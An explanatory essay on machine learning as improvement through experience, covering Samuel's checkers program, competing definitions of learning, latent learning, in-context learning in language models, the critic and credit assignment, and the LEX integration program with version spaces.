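# Machine learning as self-improvement from experience: acquiring knowledge, finding heuristics and refining knowledge bases

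## What does it mean for a machine to learn from experience?

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that get better at a task through experience. Experience is whatever a system receives from its environment and can learn from: examples, the outcomes of its own actions, or corrections. The subject took shape in the 1950s. Early programs adjusted a few dozen numbers or edited lists of explicit rules, while most current systems are neural networks, which fit billions of numbers to very large collections of data. The idea of a system that improves by doing its work has survived these changes. It is still difficult to tell what such a system has learned, because a rising score is evidence only that something in the system changed for the better.

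### Samuel's checkers program

By 1955, Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, had a working checkers (draughts) program that learned from its games. He described it in 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. Checkers suited him because its rules and goal are definite, but nobody knew a practical method for perfect play. Considering every line of play to the end of the game would have meant examining about $10^{40}$ choices of move.

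The program played by search, that is, by generating possible futures and comparing them. It worked out its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its next moves and so on, normally at least three moves deep and further when captures were pending. It gave each position at the end of these lines a score, then passed the scores back towards the present on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum,

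$$S = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n,$$

where each $f$ measures some feature of the board, such as mobility or control of the centre, and each $w$ is the weight of that feature. The weights are parameters: numbers that the design leaves open and that learning can set. (Samuel himself used "parameter" for the board features.) Controlling the centre usually helps and sometimes doesn't. A rule of thumb of this kind, which guides a search towards promising steps without guaranteeing success, is a heuristic.

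In Samuel's simpler method of using past games, the program saved each position it met in play, along with the score that the search had passed back to it. For example, if a three-move search ends at a saved position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, the program in effect looks six moves ahead. It then saves the improved score too. With some 53,000 positions on tape, the program played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that improving the middle game would take at least twenty times as many positions.

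Middle-game positions vary so much that exact matches are rare. For these positions Samuel used generalization, which means going from particular cases to something that also covers cases not yet seen. The program learned a set of weights, which determined how much each feature should count and in which direction. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38.

No one supplied Samuel's program with the true worth of a position, so it used its search to check its scores. A score based on looking several moves ahead is usually better than one computed from the current board alone. The program saved the score of the current position and, on its next turn, subtracted it from the score that the search returned. Samuel called the difference delta. If a position had scored 4 and the later score was 10, delta would be +6. The first score had been too low, so the features that had raised it should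 have had more weight and those that had lowered it less. For each feature, the program kept a running average of how often the feature's sign agreed with the sign of delta, and it set the weights from these averages.

The program did much of this while playing itself. One player, Alpha, revised its weights after each move. The other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha came out ahead. After three failures the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude attempt to move it away from a set of weights that no small change could improve. The first 28 games were erratic, and at least 20 different features held the top weight during them. After Samuel made the corrections more cautious, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. This version's strengths and weaknesses were nearly the reverse of the other version's. It played the middle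 game well but the openings poorly, and after the first 28 games it had still not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

Samuel kept one feature, the advantage in pieces, out of the learning process. He computed it separately and fixed its sign by hand. With the sign reversed, he noted, the program would play give-away checkers, and learning could only make it better at giving pieces away. A footnote in the paper gives a subtler reason. The method favours scores that agree with later scores, so a program could achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, a number that never changes and has nothing to do with good play. The fixed term ruled this out. The program could therefore learn from its games only how to meet a standard of good play that Samuel had set.

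By 1967 he had found a faster source of experience. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes a program that worked through published games by masters, from a library of about 250,000 positions. At each one it ranked the available moves and compared its ranking with the master's choice. If $L$ counts the moves it rated below the master's and $H$ those it rated equal or higher, then

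$$C = \frac{L - H}{L + H}$$

measures agreement on a scale from −1 to 1. The weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves. A newer scheme, the signature table, gives a value to each combination of features instead of adding them up one by one, and it reached 0.48.

The program's record against people is harder to interpret. The world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played by mail against a weighted-sum version in 1965 and drew one hurried game across the board. The program had earlier beaten Robert Nealey, a strong player who praised its "perfect ending". *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a page from the team behind the later checkers program Chinook, reprints the praise and rejects most of it. Samuel himself became more critical over time. Although agreement with the masters had nearly doubled, he admits in *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*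 (1980), an unpublished epilogue, that even players below master strength learned to steer the signature-table program into positions it handled very badly. He calls its improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of merit in the method.

### Three definitions of learning

Samuel's 1959 paper uses the word "learning" loosely, counting a machine as learning if it behaves in a way that people would describe as learning in a human being or an animal. He was more exact in a 1962 essay, quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'* (2021). There he wrote that a machine would learn from its experience if it automatically tested its current weights "in terms of actual performance" and had a mechanism for altering them to improve that performance.

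Bruce Buchanan, Tom Mitchell and colleagues generalised this beyond weights in *Models of Learning Systems* (1978). They define a learning system as anything that uses information "obtained during one interaction with its environment" to perform better in future ones. The improvement has to come from that information, so a checkers program that gets stronger only because its owner buys a faster computer has not learned anything.

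In 1983 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave what became the field's usual definition of learning. He defined it as adaptive changes that let a system work more efficiently and more effectively when it repeats a task or takes on other "tasks drawn from the same population". In statistics, a population is the whole collection from which a sample comes, so the definition includes generalization. A game-playing program improves on the same task when it replays a memorised win, and across the population when its weights help it in games it has never met. Simon also lists efficiency alongside effectiveness, so a program that comes to find the same moves in half the time seems to qualify.

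The version that most students now meet comes from Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*. A program learns from experience E, relative to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its results on T, as P scores them, get better with E. What this adds is bookkeeping: nobody can say that a program learns without also saying at what, by which score and from what. For checkers, the University of Washington's *Example*, a teaching slide, fills in the blanks this way:

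- T: playing checkers
- P: the percentage of games won against opponents
- E: practice games against itself

For the 1967 program, E is a library of masters' games and P is agreement with the masters' moves. By that measure, the program plainly learned. If P is again the percentage of games won, the losses to Hellman and the admissions of 1980 leave it unclear how much the program learned. The definition does not specify which P is right. The textbook page *Learning Issues*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, allows improvement to mean new skills, greater accuracy or just greater speed, but whether all of these count as learning is disputed.

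The choice of E matters too. A master's move is a direct example because it gives the right answer for that position. Montana State University's *Chapter 1*, a set of notes on Mitchell's book, points out that indirect examples, such as a lost game, require credit assignment, which means deciding which of many decisions deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. Samuel's test games ran to about 34 moves a side. He found that his program tended to credit positions that allowed a spectacular move, although the quiet moves that had prepared it deserved the credit.

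Many introductions quote another definition and attribute it to Samuel in 1959: machine learning gives computers the ability to learn "without being explicitly programmed". The sentence is not in his 1959 paper, and the biographical page *Arthur Lee Samuel* calls it a paraphrase. The closest passage in the paper is a hope that learning from experience will eventually "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". The qualifier "much of" matters because Samuel still explicitly programmed the rules, the search, the list of features and the value of a piece, and left the weights to experience. With those parts supplied, eight to ten hours of machine play were enough for the program to play better than he did.

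### Other forms that learned information can take

Learning a list of weights is a narrow form of learning. Donald Waterman's poker program, which *Models of Learning Systems* also discusses, kept its heuristics as production rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then do or conclude this". One rule might be to raise if the program's hand is strong and the opponent has bet low. When the program played badly, it altered the rules. A person can read such a rule and disagree with it, which is hard to do with a weight such as 0.19.

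Many rules of this sort, together with explicit facts, make up a knowledge base, which a system consults to do its task. An expert system is a program that uses a knowledge base to do a specialist's work, such as diagnosing an infection, and can usually cite the rules behind its conclusion. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers hoped that one general learning program would fill and refine knowledge bases in any subject. Samuel's success encouraged them, though it had taken a great deal of labour to achieve for a single board game.

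Samuel knew of a very different approach, the neural network. This is a web of simple units that each combine the signals they receive and pass on a result, and it learns by changing the strengths of the connections between them. In 1959 Samuel thought that randomly connected networks, trained by reward and punishment, should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that the networks anyone could then build were far too small. His own approach worked immediately but had to be reprogrammed for each new task. Computers have since become powerful enough to run much larger networks, which removes the obstacle of size. A language model is a large neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks.

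### Why different fields used different words

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, flourished in the early days of computing, and one of its central goals was to build machines that learn, adapt, organise or repair themselves. The control engineers who carried on part of this work needed controllers for aircraft and industrial plants whose exact behaviour they did not know. According to *Models of Learning Systems*, they generally treated learning as a synonym for adaptation, by which they meant estimating the unknown numbers in an equation whose form the designer had already chosen. Some made finer distinctions, such as defining a "learning system" as one that recovers acceptable performance within some interval after its environment changes, and a "self-repairing system" as one that does so after its own structure changes.

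In pattern recognition, which dealt with images, spoken words and radar returns, learning meant deriving rules from patterns of known class and using them to classify new ones. Researchers wanted proof that the rules would converge and keep the average loss from errors low. Researchers in symbolic AI used terms from psychology, such as concept formation and induction. They moved away from pattern recognition during the 1960s because they wanted programs to build descriptions out of symbols and relations. Patrick Winston's program, for example, derived a description of an arch from line drawings of two posts and a lintel, with the help of near misses such as posts whose lintel had fallen. Because so many vocabularies were in use, researchers could easily fail to notice that they were working on the same problem.

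Buchanan and colleagues classified systems by what they alter when they learn. Their spectrum runs from database systems, which alter assertions (single recorded facts), through adaptive control systems, which alter parameters, to concept-formation systems, which alter structures such as Winston's description of the arch. They put Samuel's 1959 work among the systems that alter parameters. That is right for the weights, but the stored positions look more like assertions, since each records the score of a position. A present-day language-model agent also learns in both ways. Training sets its parameters, and the notes it saves while working add assertions without changing those parameters.

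## Is every improvement in performance learning?

Simon's 1983 definition ties learning to doing better the next time. Paul Scott (1983) argued in *Learning* that this definition includes changes that nobody would call learning and excludes some that everybody would.

### Counterexamples in both directions

A man who puts a new blade in his razor will shave better tomorrow. That fits Simon's definition of learning, but Scott thinks it unreasonable to call every change of blade learning. *Models of Learning Systems* adds the requirement that the improvement come from information gained in an earlier interaction. Even this stricter definition can include a change of blade. If the man changes the blade because the old one scratched him, he has used information from one shave to do better at the next, but he is only applying what he found out long ago, that new blades cut better.

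Scott also gives examples of learning with no foreseeable benefit to performance. He tells his readers that he was born on a Tuesday. They have now learned this, but it is hard to imagine a task it would help them with. A technical definition could perhaps ignore such trivia, so Scott adds a harder case. A visitor to a strange town notices the public library, which is normally useless information. When a passer-by later asks the way there, the visitor can answer. The visitor learned the library's location on seeing it, when nobody could tell whether this would ever improve any performance.

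*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) recounts the classic experiments of Blodgett and Tolman, in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the same rats later entered the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to where the food or water was. Tolman and others called this latent learning, which the rats' earlier behaviour towards the food would not have revealed.

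Scott's remaining case is Samuel's checkers program. When it kept learning during games against weak opponents, it got better at beating them but worse at beating strong ones. Under Simon's definition, it both learned and did not learn, because both kinds of game belong to the same population. Mitchell's version avoids this contradiction by defining learning relative to a task T. The program learned if T is playing weak opponents and got worse if T is playing strong ones, so one cannot say that it learned without specifying T.

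### Defining learning by what the system stores

Scott preferred to look for what the ordinary uses of "learning" have in common rather than keep the performance definition as a technical term separate from them. He argued that a word survives in everyday speech because it is useful. He found that, for learning to occur, an event must influence what the system might do later, through information that the system stores and can retrieve. He therefore says that a system learns whenever it builds a "retrievable representation" of its past interactions with its environment, or, more briefly, that learning is "the organization of experience". "Retrievable" means that the system itself can both reach the representation and interpret it.

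This definition sorts the examples well. A new blade doesn't count as learning because it represents nothing. The Tuesday fact and the library count as soon as they are in memory, and so does whatever the checkers program picked up from weak players, even though it did harm. The definition also includes some processes that look more like reasoning. Scott accepts this and gives the example of truth maintenance systems, which are programs that keep stored beliefs consistent.

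Three years later Ryszard Michalski, another machine-learning researcher, defined learning as constructing or modifying representations of what is being experienced. Kocabas (1991), in *A review of learning*, describes this as moving the reference point from performance to the representation of experience. Michalski considered Simon's definition too informal, along with a similar one by Marvin Minsky about "useful changes in the workings of our minds". But his wording omits Scott's condition that the system be able to retrieve and interpret what it has stored. Without that condition, a security camera seems to learn, since it constructs a representation of the street. Michalski's later *Inferential Theory of Learning as a Conceptual Basis for Multistrategy Learning* restores purpose to the definition, treating learning as a goal-oriented process in which a learner modifies its knowledge by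 exploring its experience.

### Doyle's objection and his alternative

Jon Doyle thought the 1986 definition "profoundly mistaken". In *On Rationality and Learning* (1988), he objects that most things are not worth memorizing. Someone who memorizes the shape of the 20,000th tree leaf they see has wasted effort and cluttered their memory. The same goes for most logical consequences of what one already knows, which are either easy to work out again or unlikely to be needed. Doyle makes an exception for consequences that are very hard to derive. A coded message and a knowledge of number theory may together determine what the message says, but finding the key that makes it readable is still learning something. Thomas Dietterich, who defines learning as an increase in knowledge, would not count this as learning, because what follows from known facts is already known in principle.

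Doyle's own definition is that learning means interpreting experience by making rational changes of mental state or operation. He takes "rational" from decision theory. For each change $a$ that an agent could make to itself, one weighs the value $U$ of every possible outcome $o$ by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

The rational change is the one with the highest total by the agent's own beliefs and preferences. A person buying a camera usually wants to know how to work it and has no use for an explanation of the optics, so a salesman's general theory of cameras hinders that buyer.

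Doyle's standard fits the library case better than one might expect. Scott objected that nobody knows at the time whether a fact will be useful, but *expected* usefulness depends only on what the agent believes at the time. Noticing a library takes almost no effort and has a small chance of being useful later. The Tuesday fact probably fails the test, and here Doyle's use of "learning" differs from the ordinary one, since a person who has memorized 20,000 leaves has surely learned something, however pointless. The objection about memorizing is therefore a good argument about how a learner should spend its effort, but a weaker one about what learning is.

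Doyle concludes that no single procedure could meet this standard by making all of an agent's learning decisions rationally. One obstacle is that an agent's builders often do not know how probable strange events are, what many actions cost or how much the agent's time is worth. Doyle thinks that search, default assumptions and running estimates can reduce this problem.

Doyle regards conflicting preferences as the more serious obstacle. Scientists say they want theories to be simple, general and powerful, but these aims can conflict. Suppose simplicity ranks three theories A, B, C, from best to worst, generality ranks them B, C, A, and power ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three criteria prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a majority vote among the criteria gives no consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for merging rankings of three or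 more options can meet a short list of conditions that all look reasonable. An artificial intelligence system of Doyle's day might hold hundreds of default rules, each of which amounts to a preference about what to assume. Doyle infers that every learning procedure will be irrational in some way or have built-in biases.

This does not refute the definition, because a standard for judging changes need not be a method for making them. Doyle says that an agent can learn rationally without calculating what it is rational to do. It does make the definition hard to apply. The same change can be rational over a week and irrational over a year, or serve the designer's purposes but not the agent's. Doyle also gives an example in which better performance would be the wrong aim. Penelope, in the *Odyssey*, slowed her weaving because finishing it would have forced her to accept that her husband was dead.

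### Learning without a change in behaviour

Biologists and psychologists have had the same argument about animals for longer. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collects more than 50 definitions. Many of them, including Mitchell's, equate learning with a change in behaviour. The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the main reason for defining it this way, which is that researchers detect learning by changes in behaviour anyway, so the definition spares them speculation about hidden processes. But an animal that walks more slowly after spraining an ankle has not learned to walk slowly. As in the razor blade example, there is a change without learning, though here performance gets worse.

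Barron and colleagues propose to treat learning as processing information derived from experience to update a system's properties. They conclude that behavioural change is often good evidence of learning but is not learning itself. Researchers in each field can still use a narrower working definition that suits their experiments, provided they make clear which one they are using.

The distinction matters in laboratory experiments. In *Dissociating task acquisition from expression during learning reveals latent knowledge*, Kuchibhotla, Hindmarsh Sten and colleagues (2019) trained mice to respond to one tone for water and to hold back at another to avoid a timeout. They mixed in trials with no reward available. According to the later review *Slow or sudden*, the mice told the tones apart better on these unrewarded trials early in training, so they apparently knew more than their ordinary scores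 showed.

*Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans* describes a similar test in which people also did better without rewards, and attributes the gain to a weaker general tendency to act. If that explanation is right, the unrewarded trials did not reveal hidden knowledge of the task. A higher score is therefore ambiguous even in an experiment designed to separate learning from performance. When learning does not show in performance, the evidence for it in each of these studies is performance on some other test.

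In July 2026 Lövdén, Hansson and Voits proposed a compromise in *Learning: One definition to rule them all?*. On their definition, a system learns when it processes information from its environment and its properties change in a way that alters what it could do and how it reacts to that information. For example, someone who has learned that Paris is the capital of France will react differently when they read it again. The words "could do" are meant to address the cases of the rats and the library, and the mention of the environment is meant to exclude growth that follows a genetic programme. The definition is somewhat vague, since nobody can observe everything that a system could do. Barron's version, which *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* uses as a definition of learning in plants, is looser still.

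### Three present-day cases

These disagreements matter in practice for language models. Developers can fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, which changes its parameters (also called weights). A model with frozen parameters can still pick up a pattern from examples in a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. A language-model agent can also save notes for later tasks. The definitions apply to these three cases as follows.

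| What learning requires | Fine-tuned model | Frozen model in one conversation | Agent that saves notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting improvement at a task | Yes, if it does better | No, the gain ends with the conversation | Yes, if the notes help later |
| A retrievable representation of experience | Yes, for what it can recall and use | Yes, until the conversation ends | Yes, if the agent can find and interpret the notes |
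| Any representation of experience | Yes | Yes | Yes, even if the agent never reads them |
| A rational change | If the change is worth its cost | If the adaptation serves the agent's aims | Only for notes worth keeping |
| An update to the system's properties | Yes | If temporary activity counts as a property | If the files count as part of the system |

Fine-tuning looks like the clearest case of learning, but it is less clear what the model has learned. Language models trained on "Plato taught Aristotle" can usually say whom Plato taught but often fail when asked who taught Aristotle. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced this in small models trained from scratch on 20,000 statements and the reversals of 19,800 of them. The models recalled the remaining 200 facts in the original direction and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero at reversing the 200 from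 memory. On another of their datasets, where related facts gave strong hints, models trained in the ordinary way handled reversals fairly well. By Scott's standard, the models that failed have learned something they can retrieve in only one direction, so "retrievable" is a matter of degree.

Some researchers would deny that the model does the learning. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially *nothing*". People collect the data, choose the training method and run it, so learning is "*outsourced*" to human experts. On this view fine-tuning is partly like fitting a new razor blade, because people decide on the change in both cases. But a razor contributes nothing to its new blade, whereas training adjusts a model's parameters according to the model's own errors on the data.

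The frozen model is the most disputed case. Simon's definition, as Kocabas quotes it, requires the change to be "more or less irreversible". In-context learning fails that condition but meets Mitchell's definition, which doesn't include it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) treats it as real learning in which the work has shifted from slow changes in parameters to fast computation inside the network. An earlier experiment, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), supports part of this. When the researchers randomized the labels on the examples, LLaMa-2-70B's predictions got worse across a variety of tasks, so the model was using the labels. But it gave more weight to information near the question, which is one reason the paper concludes that this is not conventional learning.

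Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, blur the line between changing weights and leaving them alone. Let $a$ be the signal that reaches a layer with weights $W$ when the model sees only the question, and $a'$ the signal when it also sees the examples. Then

$$W a' = (W + \Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}.$$

Adding examples therefore has the same effect on that layer as removing them and making a small change to its weights. This is a good reason not to make weight changes the test of learning, but it doesn't solve the problem of permanence. The change $\Delta W$ exists only in the algebra, and it differs for every word the model processes because it depends on $a$, which also differs for every word.

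De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, accepts that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but disputes how much it achieves. In many experiments, models given many examples still had a limited ability to generalize to unseen tasks, and their accuracy varied between tasks that were formally alike. These results are evidence that the learning is weak, which is a different objection from Dupoux's.

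For the agent, the disagreement is mostly about what counts as part of the system. Writing a note changes the agent's files but not its model. Under Michalski's 1986 definition, the agent has learned as soon as it writes the note. Scott's definition requires that the agent can later find the note and understand it, which is more useful to check. Lampinen and colleagues tested how much retrieval can help by giving their models a relevant past document, usually among irrelevant ones. The models could then answer reversed questions that they had previously failed. The benefit depended on training that included practice at reversing facts within a single document, and without that practice the score was only about 12%. Because the experimenters made sure that a relevant document was present, the result doesn't show how often an agent would find the right note by itself.

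### What the performance definition is good for

Performance is still the most practical basis for comparing systems. A fine-tuned model, a frozen model given examples and an agent with notes can all take the same test, and nobody has to decide first whether $\Delta W$ is a real change or what counts as a memory. Mitchell's version requires naming the task and the score, which would also have exposed the problem with Samuel's weak opponents immediately.

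Defining learning as improved performance leaves out knowledge that has not yet found a use, and does little to show what the system has learned. Barron and colleagues report that psychologists now think an animal in a conditioning experiment learns how the stimuli are related, whereas they once thought it transferred a response from one stimulus to another. Scott similarly reinterprets the checkers program, which most accounts describe as learning the weights in a sum. He argues that the sum is a model of how the opponent plays, built on the assumption that the opponent looks ahead and tries to gain pieces. This would explain why practice against weak players made the program play worse against strong ones. Nobody could have determined which description was right from the program's wins against one kind of opponent.

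## What steps does a system go through when it learns?

To get better at a task, a system has to attempt it, find out how well it did, work out what caused the result and change the right part of itself. A system can do some of these steps well and others badly. Samuel's program could calculate how far off a score had been, but it often credited the wrong move.

### Six components

*Models of Learning Systems* divides the work of learning among six components. These are defined by function, so a real program may split one across several routines or combine two in one.

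- The performance element does the task that learning is meant to improve.
- The instance selector chooses the cases from which the system learns.
- The critic judges performance, locates what caused it and recommends a kind of change.
- The learning element turns that recommendation into a definite change in rules or parameters.
- The blackboard is a shared store. It holds the knowledge base and temporary records of what the other components have just done.
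- The world model contains everything the system takes as fixed, such as the rules of a game, the vocabulary for describing situations and the standard of good performance.

In this example, Waterman's poker program holds a pair of fours and the opponent has just bet heavily. (The hand is invented, but the procedure is Waterman's.) The instance selector uses every game state that comes up in play, including this one. The performance element goes down its list of production rules to the first one that applies, say "if you hold a pair, call", and it calls. The blackboard records which rule produced the bet.

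In one version of the program, the critic is an expert player, either human or programmed. The expert judges the call a mistake, identifies the features that mattered (the weak hand and the size of the opponent's bet), and supplies the correct decision, which was to drop out. The learning element then writes a new rule, "if your hand is weak and the opponent has bet high, drop", and inserts it before the old one, so the program reaches the new rule first the next time a similar hand comes up. The old rule still handles pairs when the bet is low.

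If the blackboard recorded only the money lost, the critic could detect that the program had played badly but could not connect the loss with a rule. The performance element should therefore record its intermediate decisions where the other components can inspect them. The boundary between the critic and the learning element is less sharp. By convention, the critic identifies what kind of change the system needs, such as dropping out more readily in similar situations, and the learning element determines whether to add a rule, narrow the condition on an old one or reduce a weight.

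Waterman also wrote a version that needs no expert present during play. It uses the opponent's next action and a set of axioms to work out whether its bet was acceptable and what a better one would have been. It looks up the relevant features in a table that Waterman prepared in advance, so the program still relies on a good deal of human judgement. The control theorist Yakov Tsypkin considered learning without a teacher something of an illusion, because whoever designs the system sets its standard of performance, even if they are absent when it runs.

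Many learning programs take whatever cases arrive, but careful selection can make the critic's job much easier. Porter (1983), in *A Survey of Induction Algorithms for Machine Learning*, explains why Winston's arch program needed near misses, which differ from the program's current description in only one feature. If a pile of blocks is not an arch and differs from the description in one way, that difference must be what disqualifies it, but if it differs in four ways, the program cannot determine which one is responsible. A tic-tac-toe program by Robin Popplestone formed rival hypotheses about what makes a position a winning one, then generated its own example positions to decide between them, although it relied on an outside critic to judge those positions.

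No system in this scheme can change its own world model. The poker program, for example, will never learn to take an opponent's hesitation into account if none of its features describes it. In practice, the designer acts as the critic in a learning loop, watching the program, changing its features or procedures and running it again. *Models of Learning Systems* proposes automating part of this by stacking systems, so that an upper one treats the whole of a lower one as its performance element. In Samuel's program, which already had two such layers, the lower layer adjusted the weights and the upper layer replaced unhelpful features with others from a fixed list. But the upper layer has its own world model, which includes that list, and however many layers are added, the top one still depends on the designer's assumptions.

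### How much should one case change?

After one correction, the poker program makes the expert's bet whenever the same situation recurs. Winston's program also adopts exactly what its critic supplies. Such systems learn fast when the data are clean, meaning every case comes with the right answer. When the data are noisy, a single wrong answer can leave them with a false assumption they never correct. Many statistical systems instead adjust only slightly after each case, which protects them from bad cases but means they need more good ones.

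A simple calculation makes the trade-off clear. Suppose a system's estimate of some quantity is $\theta$, a new case indicates the value $x$, and the system moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from one to the other:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(x - \theta).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the system adopts $x$, so one case is enough if cases are exact. With $\alpha = 0.1$ each case removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 22 cases reduce the error to about a tenth of its original size.

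Now suppose that each case carries an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The system with $\alpha = 1$ is always off by the error in its latest case, typically about $\sigma$, however long it runs. The error of the more cautious system settles at a typical size of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}},$$

which is about $0.23\,\sigma$ when $\alpha = 0.1$. So caution costs this system some twenty extra cases and removes about three quarters of the lasting error.

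A program can't move part of the way from one rule to another, so programs that learn rules need other ways to be cautious. Meta-DENDRAL looked for rules that predict how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that measures the masses of the fragments. Because its data were noisy, it considered several cases at a time when judging a rule. *Learning from Solution Paths*, a 1982 review by Sleeman, Langley and Mitchell of programs that learn from solved problems, describes another method. Pat Langley's SAGE, which learned to solve puzzles and simple algebra problems, gave each rule a strength and increased it every time it relearned the rule. Mistaken rules did little lasting harm because SAGE relearned useful rules more often and came to prefer them.

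### The critic's three tasks

In *The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems* (1981), Dietterich and Buchanan describe a full critic as one that evaluates performance, locates the part of the system responsible and recommends a change. A teacher does all three by marking an exam, circling the wrong line and noting what to revise, whereas a mark alone only evaluates performance.

A critic needs a standard to evaluate against. The standard can come from outside the system, as when Samuel's program used masters' games to learn which moves to prefer. It can also come from knowledge inside the system, such as Waterman's axioms, or from a deeper search than the program normally has time for, as when Samuel's program checked a quick score against a search several moves ahead.

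Deeper search is the most interesting source because it can supply a standard better than the program's ordinary play without anyone adding knowledge. But it ends by applying the same scoring formula to later positions, so if the formula leaves out something important, both scores may be wrong in the same way, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

Locating a fault, known as the credit assignment problem, is usually harder than detecting it. The simplest solution is to ask an expert, as the program TEIRESIAS did when it helped a specialist trace a bad conclusion to a faulty rule. Another is to factor the overall standard into smaller ones that apply to single steps. "Win the game" might become "do not lose pieces" and "keep control of the centre", so that the critic can judge each move as it is made. However, a move can fail a smaller standard and still serve the overall one. For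 example, a critic that penalises every lost piece will penalise a sacrifice that wins the game.

The critic can also run controlled experiments, changing one decision while keeping everything before it the same to see whether the outcome changes. This gives the most direct evidence about what caused the failure, but it requires a task that the system can repeat from the same starting point. Integrating a function meets this requirement, but treating a patient does not, because a doctor can't restore the patient's earlier condition to try a different drug.

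Once the critic has located the fault, its recommendation can be simple. Meta-DENDRAL's critic classed each candidate rule as acceptable, too general or too specific. It recommended adding conditions to overly general rules and deleting conditions from overly specific ones.

### LEX: learning when to integrate by parts

LEX, which Mitchell and colleagues wrote around 1980, learned heuristics for symbolic integration, or finding a formula for an integral. It began with a set of operators, the legal steps for rewriting an expression, but had no rules for when each was worth using. A problem generator proposed exercises, a problem solver attempted them, a critic labelled the steps, and a generalizer turned the labelled steps into heuristics.

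One of the operators was integration by parts:

$$\int u\,dv = uv - \int v\,du.$$

Whoever uses it has to decide which part of the integral to call $u$ and which to call $dv$, and a bad choice can make the problem harder than it was. Take $\int 3x\cos x\,dx$, and suppose the problem solver's search first finds this solution:

$$\begin{aligned}
\int 3x\cos x\,dx &= 3\int x\cos x\,dx && \text{(take out the constant)}\\
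&= 3\left(x\sin x - \int \sin x\,dx\right) && \text{(by parts, } u=x,\ dv=\cos x\,dx)\\
&= 3x\sin x + 3\cos x + C && \text{(integrate the sine).}
\end{aligned}$$

If each step costs one unit, this solution costs three.

#### Labelling the steps

The critic starts work only after the problem has been solved. Sleeman and colleagues regard this delay as the central idea in LEX, SAGE and two similar programs. Many earlier programs looked for errors in a line of search before they had solved the problem. The steps that led to a complete solution are good examples of when to use their operators.

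It is less obvious which steps are bad. What Sleeman and colleagues call the optimistic strategy, which SAGE followed, is to count every step that leaves the solution path as a mistake. But consider integrating by parts straight away, with $u = 3x$ and $dv = \cos x\,dx$. This gives

$$3x\sin x - \int 3\sin x\,dx,$$

and taking out the 3 and integrating the sine finishes the problem, again in three steps. The optimistic strategy would label this perfectly good step as bad only because the search happened to find another solution first.

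LEX was more cautious. Before labelling such a step as bad, it asked the problem solver to continue from there, with a limit on effort based on how much work the known solution had taken. A step counts as good if its path costs less than 1.15 times the best one known. Starting by parts with $u = 3x$ costs three units against three, so it passes. Now try the opposite choice, $u = \cos x$ and $dv = 3x\,dx$:

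$$\int 3x\cos x\,dx = \tfrac{3}{2}x^2\cos x + \int \tfrac{3}{2}x^2\sin x\,dx.$$

The power of $x$ has gone up. With these operators, the shortest way to finish from here takes five steps in all, 1.67 times as many as the best known solution, so the critic labels the step as bad. This is a controlled experiment because the critic compares what happens after different first steps on the same integral.

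The accuracy of the critic's labels depends on the quality of the search. If the best solution LEX has found is clumsy, the critic will label other clumsy steps as good. Searching every possible path would fix this, and Sleeman and colleagues suggest doing so at the start for a few simple but typical problems.

#### Generalizing with version spaces

The critic's labels apply to particular integrals, but a useful heuristic has to cover others too. LEX generalized using a tree of function types. In the version Porter gives, functions are either transcendental functions or polynomials. Transcendental functions divide into trigonometric (sin and cos) and explog (exp and ln). Polynomials divide into monomials, which have a single term, such as $3x$, and those with several terms.

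A heuristic for integration by parts can then be a pair of types. The pattern (monomial, cos) means integrating a monomial times a cosine by parts, with the monomial as $u$. The pattern (function, function) means integrating any product by parts, with either factor as $u$.

LEX kept every pattern that agreed with all the examples so far, a set that Mitchell calls the version space. It stored only the most specific patterns, S, and the most general ones, G, because any pattern between these bounds also agrees with the examples. It did not need to keep the old examples. When S did not cover a good step, LEX moved S up the tree to the nearest type that included both the old case and the new one. When G covered a bad step, LEX moved G down just far enough to exclude it. In the table below, the first two examples come from the integral above and the rest from further exercises.

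| Choice of $u$ and $dv$ | Label | Most specific (S) | Most general (G) | Patterns left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ and $\cos x\,dx$ | Good | (monomial, cos) | (function, function) | 12 |
| $\cos x$ and $3x\,dx$ | Bad | (monomial, cos) | (polynomial, function) and (function, transcendental) | 11 |
| $5x$ and $\sin x\,dx$ | Good | (monomial, trigonometric) | No change | 8 |
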